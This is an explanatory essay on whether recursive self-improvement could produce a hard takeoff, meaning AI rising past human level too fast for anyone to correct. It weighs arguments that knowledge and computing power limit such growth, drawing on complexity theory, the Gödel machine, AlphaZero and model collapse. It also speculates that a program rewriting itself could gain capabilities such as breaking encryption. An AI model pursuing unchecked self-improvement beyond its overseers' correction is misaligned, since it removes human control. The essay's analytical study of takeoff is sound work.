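# Knowledge and computing power as limits on a hard takeoff through recursive self-improvement

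## What is the argument that self-modification alone cannot cause a hard takeoff?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps to produce a more capable version of itself, or a successor, which then does the same. The reasoning behind it comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beat people at every intellectual activity would also beat them at designing machines. It could build a better machine, which could build a still better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He had come close to this idea in a 1951 book review, reproduced on a page of quotations titled *recursive self-improvement*, guessing that machines would pass from inferior to superior intellects at about the point where a machine could do its own programming.

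Eliezer Yudkowsky emphasized self-alteration in *AI big wins*, a 1998 mailing-list post. In that account, an AI gets smarter by working through a list of ideas, and the process continues if the AI is then smart enough to come up with a new list. Otherwise, it "has bottlenecked". In 2013, Yudkowsky identified the key issue as returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra thinking a system gains by using its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms.

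A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI within days to months, too fast for anyone outside to correct it. Many people who discuss recursive self-improvement mean something milder. *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), from METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, notes that some writers use the term for any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models, while others reserve it for strong feedback. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes a compounding loop and expresses doubt that it will arrive in a single breakthrough. The objection below applies to a hard takeoff.

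### The premises

1. What an AI system can do depends on what it knows and on how much computing power it has.
2. A program that rewrites itself makes no new observations and gets no new hardware.
3. So the pace of its improvement depends on how fast knowledge and hardware arrive from outside.

This argument rules out a hard takeoff only if knowledge and hardware arrive slowly, over years rather than weeks. People often leave that assumption unstated.

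Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* argues that people who take chess as their model can easily overlook AI's dependence on knowledge. Chess has simple, deterministic rules and no hidden information, so a program has every relevant fact from the start, and better algorithms and more computing power always make it stronger. Knowledge matters at least as much as computing power for tasks such as translating a document, inventing a technology or running an organisation. For example, a program that has to run a factory needs to know which supplier is unreliable, and it cannot learn this by editing its own source code.

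The argument tacitly assumes that capability depends only on knowledge and computing power. If one program can get more than another out of the same facts and the same chips, then capability also depends on the quality of the program, which self-modification can change. A defender of the argument has to deny that programs differ in this way, show that the gains from better programs are small or soon run out, or count program quality as part of knowledge or computing power.

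### Mahoney on the SL4 list

Much of the argument goes back to posts that Matt Mahoney, a programmer best known for his text-compression software, wrote in 2008 for SL4, a mailing list on superhuman AI. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, posted on 15 June, Mahoney (2008) asked whether anyone had a model of recursive self-improvement, meaning a simulated environment in which agents raise their own intelligence or some suitable stand-in for it.

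Mahoney did not allow the agents to rely on an outside fitness test. This excludes genetic algorithms, where the agents change at random and a function they did not choose picks the survivors. He also did not allow them to receive outside information on how to improve; they "have to figure it out for themselves". Five days later he tightened the rules to require that the parent have sole authority to judge its children's fitness.

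His post also listed arguments on both sides. In favour, he noted that people improve themselves through schooling, practice and reading, though he added that this was arguably not the real thing. He also argued that Moore's law, the long-running growth in chip performance, would give computers the power of a human brain within a few decades, or sooner with more efficient algorithms. Raising a machine's intelligence should then be a simple matter of upgrading its hardware. His last argument was that evolution used only about 10⁷ bits of genetic information to produce brains that can learn 10⁹ bits. Since a brain can hold a hundred times more information than was needed to specify it, he saw nothing in human cognition that would stop us from understanding our own code.

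He countered that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity, meaning one whose shortest description is longer. He also argued that an agent able to reliably produce or test a smarter agent would already be that smart. He added that nobody knows how to test for an IQ above 200, and that he knew of no non-evolutionary model of self-improvement in people, animals, machines or software.

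Among the points listed in favour of recursive self-improvement, schooling brings in other people's knowledge, and both Moore's law and the hardware upgrade require a chip factory. By Mahoney's own conditions, most of the case for recursive self-improvement therefore depends on outside knowledge and hardware, not self-modification alone.

In September messages quoted in *A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008), Mahoney tried to define exactly what counts as recursive self-improvement. He did not think it was impossible, since he had written what he called a "rather trivial" self-improving program. He listed some examples that might qualify: books on how to write books, software that helps to engineer software, computer-aided design of faster computers, and genetic engineering for larger human brains. He excluded machine learning, human education, evolution, the development of language and culture,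 and economic development. The difference, he thought, was that recursive self-improvement "does not make use of external information not available at the start". The agents must already know the goal, how to compute it, and how to test whether they are getting closer.

Under Mahoney's strict definition, the rise of today's language models was not self-improvement, because they got their abilities by machine learning on text that people wrote. The definition also makes it true by definition that a self-improving program receives no outside information, which is one of the argument's premises. Whether anyone would build an AI under that restriction is still an open question. Thomas McCabe (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, thought the issue moot for a related reason: the input to any real-world device is enormously complex.

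Denis, another member of the list, went further than Mahoney and called a program's "rewriting itself" an illusion. He argued that a program occupying C memory cells gains at most the use of those cells by overwriting itself, because there is no deep distinction between program and data on a general-purpose computer, and that C is a constant, which stops mattering for large problems. Mahoney partly agreed. He conceded that, under the definitions in his own draft paper, he could not distinguish a self-rewriting program from an ordinary program with a goal whose output would improve if it ran longer. If that is right, a program could get the benefits of rewriting itself by running longer, so what it needs is more computing time.

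The 2008 posts contain the knowledge half of the objection but very little of the hardware half. Mahoney listed hardware upgrades as an argument *for* self-improvement, and he was willing to count computer-aided chip design as an example of it. Hardware later became part of the objection. In February 2019 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, signing as Ben G, answered him on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence. Goertzel granted the value of huge amounts of hardware and sensors but thought that Mahoney exaggerated it and underplayed the acceleration available from fundamentally better algorithms. They also disagreed about how fast human knowledge could be collected. The message Goertzel was answering put the rate at about 150 words a minute, the speed at which a person communicates. Goertzel said that this made no sense, since face-recognition systems had learned from masses of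 photographs at once and an AI that understood language would read the Web. Developments over the next few years supported Goertzel on this point.

Mahoney (2025) still treats knowledge as a limit. In *The Future of AI*, he recalls his 2013 estimate that automating human labour would cost $1 quadrillion, mostly to collect about a gigabit of knowledge from each person as fast as people can speak or type. He also repeats that even very simple programs can recursively self-improve. He objects to treating human intelligence as a single threshold that an AI crosses once. He says computers have long been smarter than people on some tests and not on others.

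### The bootstrap fallacy

An older doubt rests on experience rather than information theory. J. Storrs Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, examined what AI researchers called the "bootstrap fallacy", the belief, mistaken in their view, that a machine could go on improving itself without bound. People had tried to build such systems for half a century, and each one stopped improving at a disappointingly low level. The most cited examples were AM and Eurisko, two programs by Douglas Lenat that searched for new concepts and new rules of thumb. They came closer than anything else to the learning people wanted, but they too stalled. So did genetic programming, which breeds programs by mutation and selection. Hall attributed this to search, because the next useful change is harder to find in a more complex structure.

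He accepted that the record supported the charge and asked whether it held for every possible machine. He called the missing property "universality", a level of capability at which a program can improve itself without limit. Animals seem to lack it. A chimpanzee will never build a chimp-level AI, however long it works, and individual humans don't show runaway improvement either. Another argument concerns inductive bias, the built-in assumptions that any learner needs to generalise. Strong assumptions make learning fast but only over a narrow range, while weak ones make it too slow to be useful, so a practical learner with no limits seems impossible.

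Hall's counterexample was evolution, which by the same reasoning should have stalled at single-celled life but did not. He found an argument about science most compelling. One scientist has a limited memory, a limited lifespan and a tendency to get stuck in a wrong idea, but the scientific community as a whole shows no upper bound on what it can learn. Anyone who can build a human-level machine can build a community of them. Hall concluded that universality is possible.

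Hall's examples answer the bootstrap charge better than they answer Mahoney. Scientists run experiments, which bring in facts that nobody knew before. Natural selection is an outside fitness test, which Mahoney had excluded. Both examples are therefore consistent with the claim that a sealed-off program cannot improve itself very far.

Hall did not expect a hard takeoff either. He argued that unlimited feedback would become possible only once there was a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. He estimated that only the top ten or so supercomputers of 2007 could run even one human-level AI. He also predicted that early human-level AIs would work as secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, because automatic programming was one of the least developed parts of the field. That prediction now looks wrong, since the Institute for Security and Technology points out that AI systems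 inside the leading companies automate portions of their own development.

His question about a threshold is still open. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) conjectures that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if the first self-improving program in the chain has a particular introspective structure. This would be a threshold like the one John von Neumann sought for self-reproducing machines. The paper does not estimate how fast improvement would go.

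### Editing code, learning from the world, acquiring hardware

Much of the disagreement comes from using "self-improvement" for three different activities. A system can edit its own code, learn from the world (by reading, measuring or trying things out), or get more or faster machines. Good's argument doesn't need to distinguish them, since a designer of better machines could presumably use all three.

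Self-modification is hard to define. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Is there a recursive self improvement hierarchy* suggested a test: one agent has self-modified into another only if the new agent has the same hardware resources as the old. This excludes gains from added hardware. The post points out that "rewriting its own source code" is also a poor description of self-modification. Many AI programs keep their goals and some of their methods in data structures, so they could change a great deal without changing any code. Two programs might also modify each other for their own purposes, so that both improve although neither modifies itself.

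So it is more useful to ask where the new information came from than which bits changed. Suppose a language model retrains its own weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) on this week's laboratory results. The model edited itself, but the gain came from the laboratory. Turing's 1950 proposal, which Hall takes as his starting point, also relied on outside information. Turing wanted to write a small "child machine" and then teach it, hoping that the program itself would need little mechanism and the teaching would supply the rest.

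Better hardware alone can also make an AI much faster. Hall calculated from Moore's law that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software would run a thousand times faster on hardware of the same cost. It could read a book in one second and finish a college course in ten minutes. He treated this speed as separate from the question of whether there is a limit to what the system can learn.

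Defenders of the argument accept that a system improves when it learns from the world or gets more chips. They claim that self-modification alone cannot take a system from human level to far beyond it in weeks, and that any process that does so will go only as fast as it can acquire knowledge and computing power. An AI that read the whole Web in a month or took over a data centre in an afternoon would challenge their unstated assumption that acquiring these is slow, but not their claim about self-modification.

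### What "knowledge" and "computing power" mean

The remaining weakness is the wording of the first two premises, whose key terms are both loose enough to dispute. If knowledge means facts that somebody has observed, a program gains none by rewriting itself. But a program that has the rules of chess and has never analysed a position does not know how to win, and it can find out by calculation, without any new observation. Similarly, a mathematician who proves a theorem from axioms she already knew has learned something in the ordinary sense.

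*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) argues that self-modification alone does not expand the set of problems a system can solve in principle. Suppose a computer with access to certain sources of information could calculate every step of a self-revision process: the starting state, each change, each test of a change and the final output. A computer with the same sources could then solve any problem that the whole process can solve. However, the paper adds that replacing a system's controller with a much better program can improve performance without adding any such information. The limit applies to what a system could solve given unlimited time, while a system in a hard takeoff has only weeks.

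Computing power is also ambiguous. It can mean the number of operations the chips perform, which no edit to the program will raise, or the amount of useful work that results. A program that reaches the same result with a tenth of the operations is, for that task, as good as ten times the hardware. Denis, who had called self-rewriting an illusion in September 2008, described self-improvement in October as finding ways to solve problems with less time and memory. He thought the way to do this was to add knowledge about which problems actually occur and stop preparing for all the others. If so, knowledge and computing power are partly interchangeable, since a system that knows more needs to compute less. A single tenfold reduction in operations would still fall far short of a hard takeoff, which would require continuing reductions, each making the next easier to find.

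## Can a program gain knowledge by rewriting itself?

In 2008, Matt Mahoney listed arguments against recursive self-improvement, including the mathematical claim that a Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity. This claim is slightly wrong, but Mahoney also proved a corrected version, which shows that a program rewriting itself without any input can increase its complexity only by a very small amount. Most of the dispute is about a separate question, whether a program can become more capable without becoming more complex.

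### Algorithmic complexity

The algorithmic complexity of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. *Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (1990), a handbook chapter, gives the example of a string of n ones. The program "print n ones" produces it, and only the number n gets longer as the string grows. Writing n in binary takes about log₂ n digits, so a string of a million ones has a complexity of at most about 20 bits, plus a fixed amount for the print instruction. A short program can also print the digits of π, which look patternless and go on forever. But almost every record of a million coin tosses has no description much shorter than itself, so a program that prints it has to contain it.

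The definition counts only a program's length, not its running time. A program that prints its answer at once can have the same length as one that needs a trillion years.

### Mahoney's theorem

Mahoney had to define what makes one program better than another before he could prove anything. Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* sets out Mahoney's definitions. A goal is a function G that gives every natural number a score. A program P runs for up to t steps and outputs a number, or zero if it has not finished by then. P has the goal G if increasing t never lowers its score and, for every t, some larger t raises it. Roughly, a program Q improves on P if both have the goal G and Q scores higher than P for the same t.

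Mahoney makes the process recursive by reserving the input −1, for which a program prints another program instead of an answer. P₁ is recursively self-improving if P₁ prints P₂, P₂ prints P₃ and so on forever, and each program improves on the one before.

Such programs are easy to write. Suppose the goal is to name a large number, and program number k outputs k times its allowance. Given the input −1, it instead prints a copy of itself with k raised by one. Each program does better than the one before it and the sequence never ends, but nobody would say the thousandth program understands more than the first.

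Mahoney's result is that the complexity of the nth program grows only as O(log n), meaning no faster than some constant multiple of log n. The proof is short:

1. P₁ is a definite program with some complexity, K(P₁).
2. Running P₁ on −1 gives P₂, running P₂ on −1 gives P₃, and no step uses anything except the current program.
3. So one can write a "driver" program that contains P₁, a loop that runs the current program on −1 and replaces it with the output, and the number n, which fixes when to stop.
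4. The driver outputs Pₙ, so the shortest program for Pₙ is no longer than the driver.
5. The driver's length is K(P₁), plus a fixed number of bits c for the loop, plus about log₂ n bits for the number n.

In symbols, K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + log₂ n + c. (Strictly, the driver also needs a few bits to mark where the number ends.) A million generations add about 20 bits and a billion add about 30, which is less than the roughly 33 bits in a ten-digit telephone number. Those bits aren't useful, because they only record how many generations have passed.

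Mahoney's original claim was wrong about the log n term. Peter de Blanc, in a message that McCabe quoted on the SL4 list, imagined a machine that copies itself and adds one to a model number stored in its memory. Its descendants are all different, and only finitely many machines are no more complex than the original, so some descendant must be more complex. The first such descendant has a parent simpler than itself. A machine can therefore output a more complex machine, but only a slightly more complex one.

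Yampolskiy takes the theorem to imply that very little knowledge gain is possible in practice, even if recursive self-improvement is possible in theory. This applies only to a closed program, which receives no outside input after it starts. If the seventh program in the sequence downloads an encyclopedia, the driver needs a copy too, and the ceiling rises by the number of bits needed to encode it. *Complexity and Intelligence* makes the same point about closed systems in general and adds a source of true randomness as another exception.

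### Information about something outside

The exception for randomness shows that complexity is a poor measure of knowledge. A program that can toss a coin can append a million results to its own code, which makes it about a million bits more complex but no better at anything. The objection therefore has to be about information *on a particular subject*, such as tomorrow's weather or the honesty of a supplier.

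The data processing inequality, a result in information theory, limits what a program can learn about the world by rewriting itself. Let X be a fact about the world, Y everything the program holds at the start, and Z whatever the program turns itself into by working on Y, possibly using random numbers generated independently of X and Y. Then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), where I stands for mutual information, the number of bits of uncertainty about one thing that another removes. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight, and a witness who is right nine times in ten reports the result to the program. The report provides about 0.53 bits of information about the toss. However the program rewrites itself, neither it nor any successor will name the right side more than nine times in ten without another report.

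The computer scientist Leonid Levin proved a counterpart for algorithmic complexity, known as conservation of information. Running a program on a string can increase the string's information about a target by at most roughly the program's length. Random guessing does not avoid this limit, because the chance of gaining m bits about the target that way is at most about one in 2ᵐ. Both results apply to self-rewriting, since it is a kind of processing.

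In a related argument, Benthall (2017) used a Bayesian model of a reasoning agent in *Don't Fear the Reaper* to argue that self-modification alone can improve an agent's predictions of its environment only to a limited extent. He concluded that concern about an AI making itself superintelligent in this way is misplaced. A Bayesian agent starts with a set of probabilities, called a prior, and revises them by a fixed rule as evidence arrives. If it already applies the rule perfectly, it can rewrite only the prior, and it would expect any change to the prior to make its predictions worse on average, so it needs new evidence to improve.

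But no real system applies the rule perfectly, because the calculations are far too long. An agent that does them badly can make better predictions from the same evidence by learning to do them well. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which limits what anyone could extract from the program's data, because most programs extract much less than that limit.

### Does predicting more require a more complex program?

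A limit on bits limits ability only if the two are connected. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, showed a connection in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). His predictors read a sequence of zeros and ones and guess each digit before they see it. A predictor succeeds on a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg proved that a predictor that succeeds on every computable sequence up to a given complexity must itself have about that complexity.

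For any predictor p, he constructs a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of p's prediction, so p gets every digit wrong. The sequence can be described by p and a few lines of code that reverse its predictions. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence barely more complex than itself, so a predictor that can predict every sequence of complexity up to n bits must contain about n bits or more.

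Combined with Mahoney's theorem, this makes the objection look strong. A closed program that starts with 10,000 bits and rewrites itself a million times ends up with about 10,020, plus a constant for the loop. If that constant is small, the program cannot have become a predictor that can learn to predict every sequence of complexity up to 11,000 bits. So on at least one measure of ability, a program gains almost nothing by rewriting itself.

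This scale is odd, though, because Legg requires success on every sequence of a given complexity, including those built to defeat the predictor being tested. Weather and protein folding are not designed to defeat a predictor. An opponent with a copy of the program could produce such sequences, but it would need more computing time than the program, since it has to run the program at every step and then reverse the answer. The theorem also shows only that a program must be complex to predict every sequence of complexity up to n bits, so a complex program may still predict nothing well.

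In *What would be the simplest system capable of recursive self improvement*, Mahoney cites Legg's paper and comes close to the same doubt. He asks whether a simpler program could make up for knowing less with brute-force computation. He guesses that the minimum complexity might be that of the underlying hardware or programming language, plus a model of the environment whose complexity nobody knows.

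### The "Contra Anton" exchange

A Twitter user called Anton, who posts as atroyn, argues that a program cannot improve itself because it would have to print a program more complex than itself, which it cannot do. He defines intelligence as the ability to make correct predictions from the available information, and reasons that a more intelligent program must be more complex because it captures more of the world's complexity. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes his argument and replies to it.

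The LessWrong post argues that a better predictor need not be more complex. A predictor's complexity is the complexity of the rule it uses to turn observations into predictions. An ideal Bayesian reasoner follows a short rule. It needs a prior (the post suggests Solomonoff's, which favours observations that short programs would produce) and a method of approximation that keeps the calculations finite. A bad reasoner goes wrong differently in each situation, and a full description of it has to include all those mistakes, so it can be far more complex than the ideal reasoner even though it is worse at everything.

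The comments under the post give simpler examples. One program stores a hundred measurements of a ball thrown on the Moon and draws straight lines between them. Another stores the ball's starting position, its velocity and the strength of lunar gravity, and calculates a parabola. The second program is shorter and more accurate. A program might also contain several megabytes of false information, and deleting it would make the program both simpler and better. Yampolskiy repeats the complexity objection, but he also expects that, if intelligence has an upper limit, successful systems will shrink their source code to gain speed until they find the smallest program with the maximum ability.

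Anton's argument does hold if, as one commenter reads him, he is assuming that the starting program is the *shortest* program that predicts as well as it does. Any program that predicts better then has to be longer, and the starting program can print it only if the difference is tiny.

The assumption is very hard to believe of any actual program. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if human programmers, or the training process behind a language model, had produced the shortest possible program with those abilities. Another commenter points out that most programs are not the best of their length, that a first self-improving AI written by people is unlikely to be, and that its successor might not be either. The commenter who defends Anton's logic also does not see why a shortest program could not improve itself while working out its answer. The shortest program that makes a good prediction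 might do so by writing a better predictor and running it.

Someone else objects that the argument would also rule out evolution and the mental growth of a child, but neither of those is a closed program. A stronger comment asks whether Anton means the complexity of the program alone or of the program with its data. An interpreter, a program that runs other programs, has a small fixed complexity but can do whatever the most complex program in the world can do, if given that program as data. This helps explain why a small program can become very capable, but the capability comes from outside, as Mahoney would expect.

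### Complexity ignores running time

Even if Anton had been right about better predictors, the argument would still have a larger gap. The product of two random 1,024-bit prime numbers has about 2,048 bits and completely determines its factors. A few lines of code can find them by trying one divisor after another, so the factors add almost no complexity to a program that already has the product. But trying every divisor could take around 10³⁰⁸ attempts. Much faster methods exist, though no publicly known one comes close to factoring a number this size on today's computers.

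Suppose someone gives the program the two factors. The program's algorithmic complexity hardly changes, but it can now read messages it could not read before, because numbers of this kind protect much encrypted traffic.

Mahoney had himself considered factoring as a test that agents could use to check their own improvement, since the answer is hard to find and easy to verify. He worried that nobody has proved factoring to be hard. People suspect it is because so many have tried and failed to break RSA encryption, but Peter Shor had already found a fast method for quantum computers. A fast method for ordinary computers may also exist. If it does, it follows from the rules of arithmetic, and a closed program could in principle discover it. The program would then become vastly more capable while its complexity rose by only a few bits.

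Other arguments against self-improvement also leave out speed. Yampolskiy offers a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem, then rewrites itself and can. The rewriting was part of how it reached the solution, so the original program could solve the problem, which contradicts the assumption. Like *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, this proof is about what a program could solve given unlimited time, so it leaves open how much faster the rewritten program can be. One commenter on the LessWrong post reduces Anton's argument to the same idea, that a machine can only build machines it could simulate, so building them seems pointless. The new machine may still be worth building because it may run much faster than the simulation.

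Another comment under *Contra Anton* compares two versions of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned Go from games against itself, one that has played a single practice game and one that has played 10²⁰. Their source code differs only in the number of games, about four characters, so their complexity is practically the same, but the second version can play much better Go right away. McCabe made the same point about hardware in 2008, when he said that a billion PCs are not much more complex than one PC but can do far more thinking.

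The gains from rewriting may still be small. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs faster, applied to its own code. The first pass might speed it up by 20% and the second by 3%, and after a few more there would be nothing left to gain. The figures are illustrative, but the example shows that a program can improve itself without new information and still quickly run out of improvements.

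### Information for an observer with limited computing power

One way to repair the argument is to define information differently. Both Levin's law and the data processing inequality measure information as an observer with unlimited computing power would. Cryptographers use a more practical standard, under which a string counts as random if no feasible calculation can tell it apart from coin tosses. By that standard, and on widely believed but unproved assumptions, calculation alone can expand a short secret number into millions of random-looking bits. An observer with unlimited computing power could tell that a short program produced those bits, but to anyone else they would look like millions of bits of new information.

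Conservation also fails in the other direction. Suppose someone encrypts a letter with a 2,048-bit public key. By the unlimited standard, the encrypted text and the key together contain everything in the letter, because anyone with enough time could factor the key and read it. An observer who cannot factor the key learns almost nothing from the same data. If that observer finds a fast way to factor, they can read the whole letter without receiving anything new from outside.

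So a closed program might learn where a ship is or what a company plans to charge by decrypting the letter. These are ordinary facts about the world that the program did not know before. A defender of Mahoney can reply that the program already had them in encrypted form. That is true, and the theorem holds in that sense, but decrypting the letter still reveals the sender's secrets to the program.

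### The Gödel machine

The purest example of improvement without new facts is a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. His paper *Gödel Machines* describes a computer that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, which deals with the environment, and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function that scores expected future reward, taking into account the computation used. The proof searcher goes through pairs of candidate rewriting programs and proofs, looking for a proof that running the program now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone. As soon as it finds one, the machine runs that program, which may replace all of the machine's code, including the proof searcher.

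If the machine leaves its code alone, it keeps searching. Before it switches, it must therefore prove that switching now is better than waiting for whatever the old code might find later. This is why Schmidhuber calls every accepted rewrite globally optimal, given the machine's resources and its initial way of searching for proofs.

A Gödel machine can gain mostly speed by rewriting itself. Marcus Hutter had already designed general problem solvers that are, in theory, about as fast as any provably correct method, apart from a constant. But Schmidhuber says that these constants typically slow the solvers by a factor of more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Hutter's systems cannot remove the constants because they cannot change the code that contains their proof searchers. A Gödel machine could start out as one of Hutter's systems, prove that some part of it wastes time, and replace that part.

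If such a machine runs without input, Mahoney's theorem applies to it. Its starting code and axioms determine everything it does, and its complexity rises by at most the logarithm of its running time, plus a constant. It may still become faster by an astronomical factor. In principle, then, a program can improve greatly while gaining almost no new information.

In practice the design has gone nowhere near that far, and nobody has built a complete Gödel machine. Such a machine must skip any change it cannot prove to be an improvement, and Schmidhuber grants that a realistic one also misses improvements whose proofs do not fit within its time and memory. Yampolskiy adds an obstacle from logic: by Löb's theorem, a sufficiently powerful consistent formal system cannot prove its own soundness. A program runs into this obstacle when certifying a successor that reasons from the same axioms. The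 LessWrong reply to Anton calls the choice of axioms a much more interesting question than the successor's complexity.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) argues that no general procedure can decide whether a given change is an improvement. It also finds that the builders of working self-modifying systems have abandoned proof for statistical tests. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a recent system that rewrites its own code and is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, relies on external benchmarks and human-written criteria.

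### Wang's model and the cost of judging

Wang (2018), in *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, calculates how quickly a system could find the best program if checking whether a rewrite was an improvement took no computing power. His model has a finite set of programs, each of which only picks another program from the set at random, with its own fixed odds. The system starts with one program, runs it, switches to the program it picks if that one has a better score, and repeats. A program's score is the average number of steps the system will need to get from it to the best program.

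Wang works through an example with four programs, of which program 1 is the best. Program 2 proposes program 1 three times out of four, so it needs 4/3 steps on average to find it. Program 3 proposes all four with equal odds, so on its own it needs four steps on average. If the system switches to program 2 as soon as program 3 proposes it, the average falls to 8/3. The entire saving comes from switching to a better searcher once one is found, which makes the example a minimal case of recursive self-improvement.

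Wang then ran simulations with up to 2²⁰ programs, a little over a million. The starting program chose among all of them at random, and every other program chose from a random subset of between 10 and 100. Blind guessing would need about a million tries on average to find the best one. In the simulations, the number of steps grew only with the logarithm of the number of programs, so doubling the set added a roughly constant number of steps. In 100 runs on a single set of the largest size, the system found the best program every time.

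Wang himself says the scores are the weak point. He computed them in advance, which took longer than checking every program in the set would have. The scores contain no outside information, since they are calculated from the programs' odds, but the search looks fast because so much of the computation was done before it started.

Wang suggests replacing the perfect score with a practical evaluator to decide whether a change is an improvement. It could, for example, test each program on some design tasks. He leaves open how the process would behave if the scores were noisy or biased. In 2008, Mahoney had imagined a contest in which a parent program and a modified copy set each other problems that are easy to check but may be hard to solve, and the loser is removed. He thought the scheme would fail because a random change makes the copy worse on average, and the contest does not measure intelligence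 accurately enough to make up for that.

### What a closed program cannot find out

The theorem does establish that a closed program gains no facts about the world that its code and data did not already imply, either for certain or with some probability. For example, it cannot learn how tomorrow's coin toss will land, however many times it rewrites itself.

How much that limits a program depends on what the program starts with. Johannes Kepler relied mostly on observations Tycho Brahe had already made to work out that Mars moves in an ellipse. A closed program with Brahe's tables could have done the same, learning something no astronomer knew without any new data. But it could not have learned that Jupiter has moons, because nothing in the tables depended on them.

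The programs in Mahoney's proof can start with almost no knowledge, and the proof sets a severe limit on how much they can gain. A modern AI system starts with a large share of what people have written down, including measurements that nobody has fully analysed and papers in different fields that no one person has read together. Nobody has measured how much more could be deduced from this material. A system that received no new data could spend a long time deducing it, but it could not learn the result of an experiment that nobody had run unless the existing evidence already pointed to the answer.

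## Can a system learn from its own output?

A system that receives no new data can still draw conclusions from the data it has, but it needs a way to check which are right. Mahoney thought self-improvement would fail at this step, because a parent program that could reliably test a smarter child would already be as smart as the child.

For many tasks, an evaluator can be far simpler than what it judges, because checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Someone who knows only the rules of chess can tell which of two grandmasters won a game. A proof checker, a program that tests whether each line of a mathematical proof follows from earlier ones, can have only a few thousand lines of code and still confirm a proof that took mathematicians years to find.

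A system can improve by guessing if its answers are easy to check. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in a hundred attempts and has a perfect checker. In 300 attempts it has a 95% chance of getting at least one right answer, and training on the answers that pass may help it succeed more often. But when right answers are rare, the checker has to be very accurate. In 10,000 attempts, the model would get about 100 right answers. A checker that passes all of those and 1% of the wrong answers would let through about 99 wrong ones, so about half of the answers the model trains on would be wrong.

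Mahoney's claim is stronger where judging takes roughly the same skill as doing. Anyone who can tell which of two research plans will matter already has much of the skill needed to write a good one, and no short program can make that judgment.

### AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero is the best-known system that learned from rules alone. It learned chess without any human games. Its neural network estimates which moves in a position are good and who will win. Before each move, a search uses the network to explore hundreds of continuations. Because the search looks ahead, it usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. AlphaZero then trains the network to predict the search's choice and the final result of the game. With the network's improved estimates, later searches find better moves.

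In 2018 DeepMind reported in *Science* that AlphaZero had played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. After about four hours, it overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs.

AlphaZero learned which openings work and when to sacrifice a piece for an attack. The rules of chess imply all of this without stating it, because they determine the result of every position under perfect play. AlphaZero learned it by calculation, without observing anything outside the game, so its success is consistent with the complexity theorem and the other limits on what a closed program can find out. It could not have learned which openings a particular grandmaster tends to misplay, however many games it played against itself.

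AlphaZero also comes close to Mahoney's strict definition of recursive self-improvement, because it had the goal and the test from the start. It falls short of full recursion because people wrote the search and the training procedure, and the program never changed either.

Calculating the knowledge took a lot of computing power. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. AlphaZero therefore answers the part of the objection about knowledge by relying more on hardware. It also had a perfect simulator. Nobody has one for a factory or a living cell, so a system would need physical experiments to learn about those.

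Tom Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, set out when this kind of learning can work more generally. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, argues that an agent in a closed system can master any desired capability under three conditions:

- The feedback it gets is informative enough and matches what its designers actually want.
- Its experience covers a broad enough range of situations.
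- It has enough capacity and resources.

Chess meets all of these conditions. The result of a game is accurate feedback, and because AlphaZero always faced an equally strong opponent, its games kept producing new kinds of positions. DeepMind supplied the resources. Schaul thinks that a language system could likewise go vastly beyond its initial data, limited only by time and by the risk that its feedback drifts from the designers' aims. His position paper offers an argument but no experiments. He also assumes that resources are not a bottleneck, but whether they are is half of the dispute over a hard takeoff.

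### Training on unchecked output

Without feedback, a system that trains on its own output tends to get worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration of this effect, which they called model collapse, in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text, trained the next model on text the first had generated, and repeated this for several generations. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church building produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

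Collapse starts with the loss of rare items. A fact that appears in one of every thousand examples has about a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of a thousand. If it is absent, the next model cannot learn it or pass it on. Over generations, the unusual cases disappear and the models' own mistakes make up more of the data.

The result depends heavily on discarding the real data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random tenth of the original text in every round, the models got only slightly worse. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also in 2024, kept all the earlier data and added each generation's output to it. Their models did not collapse, and they proved that for a simple statistical model the error stays below a fixed limit no matter how many generations follow. No AI company has to discard its human-written text, so model collapse is a weak argument against self-improvement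 in practice. But keeping that text only prevents decline and does not provide the rapid gains that a hard takeoff needs.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) argue in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that if a successor learns only to reproduce its predecessor's output, perfect training gives back the same model. Imperfect training gives a different model, but nothing in the process makes it a better one. To improve, a system needs some way to judge which changes are improvements, and it cannot get that by imitating itself.

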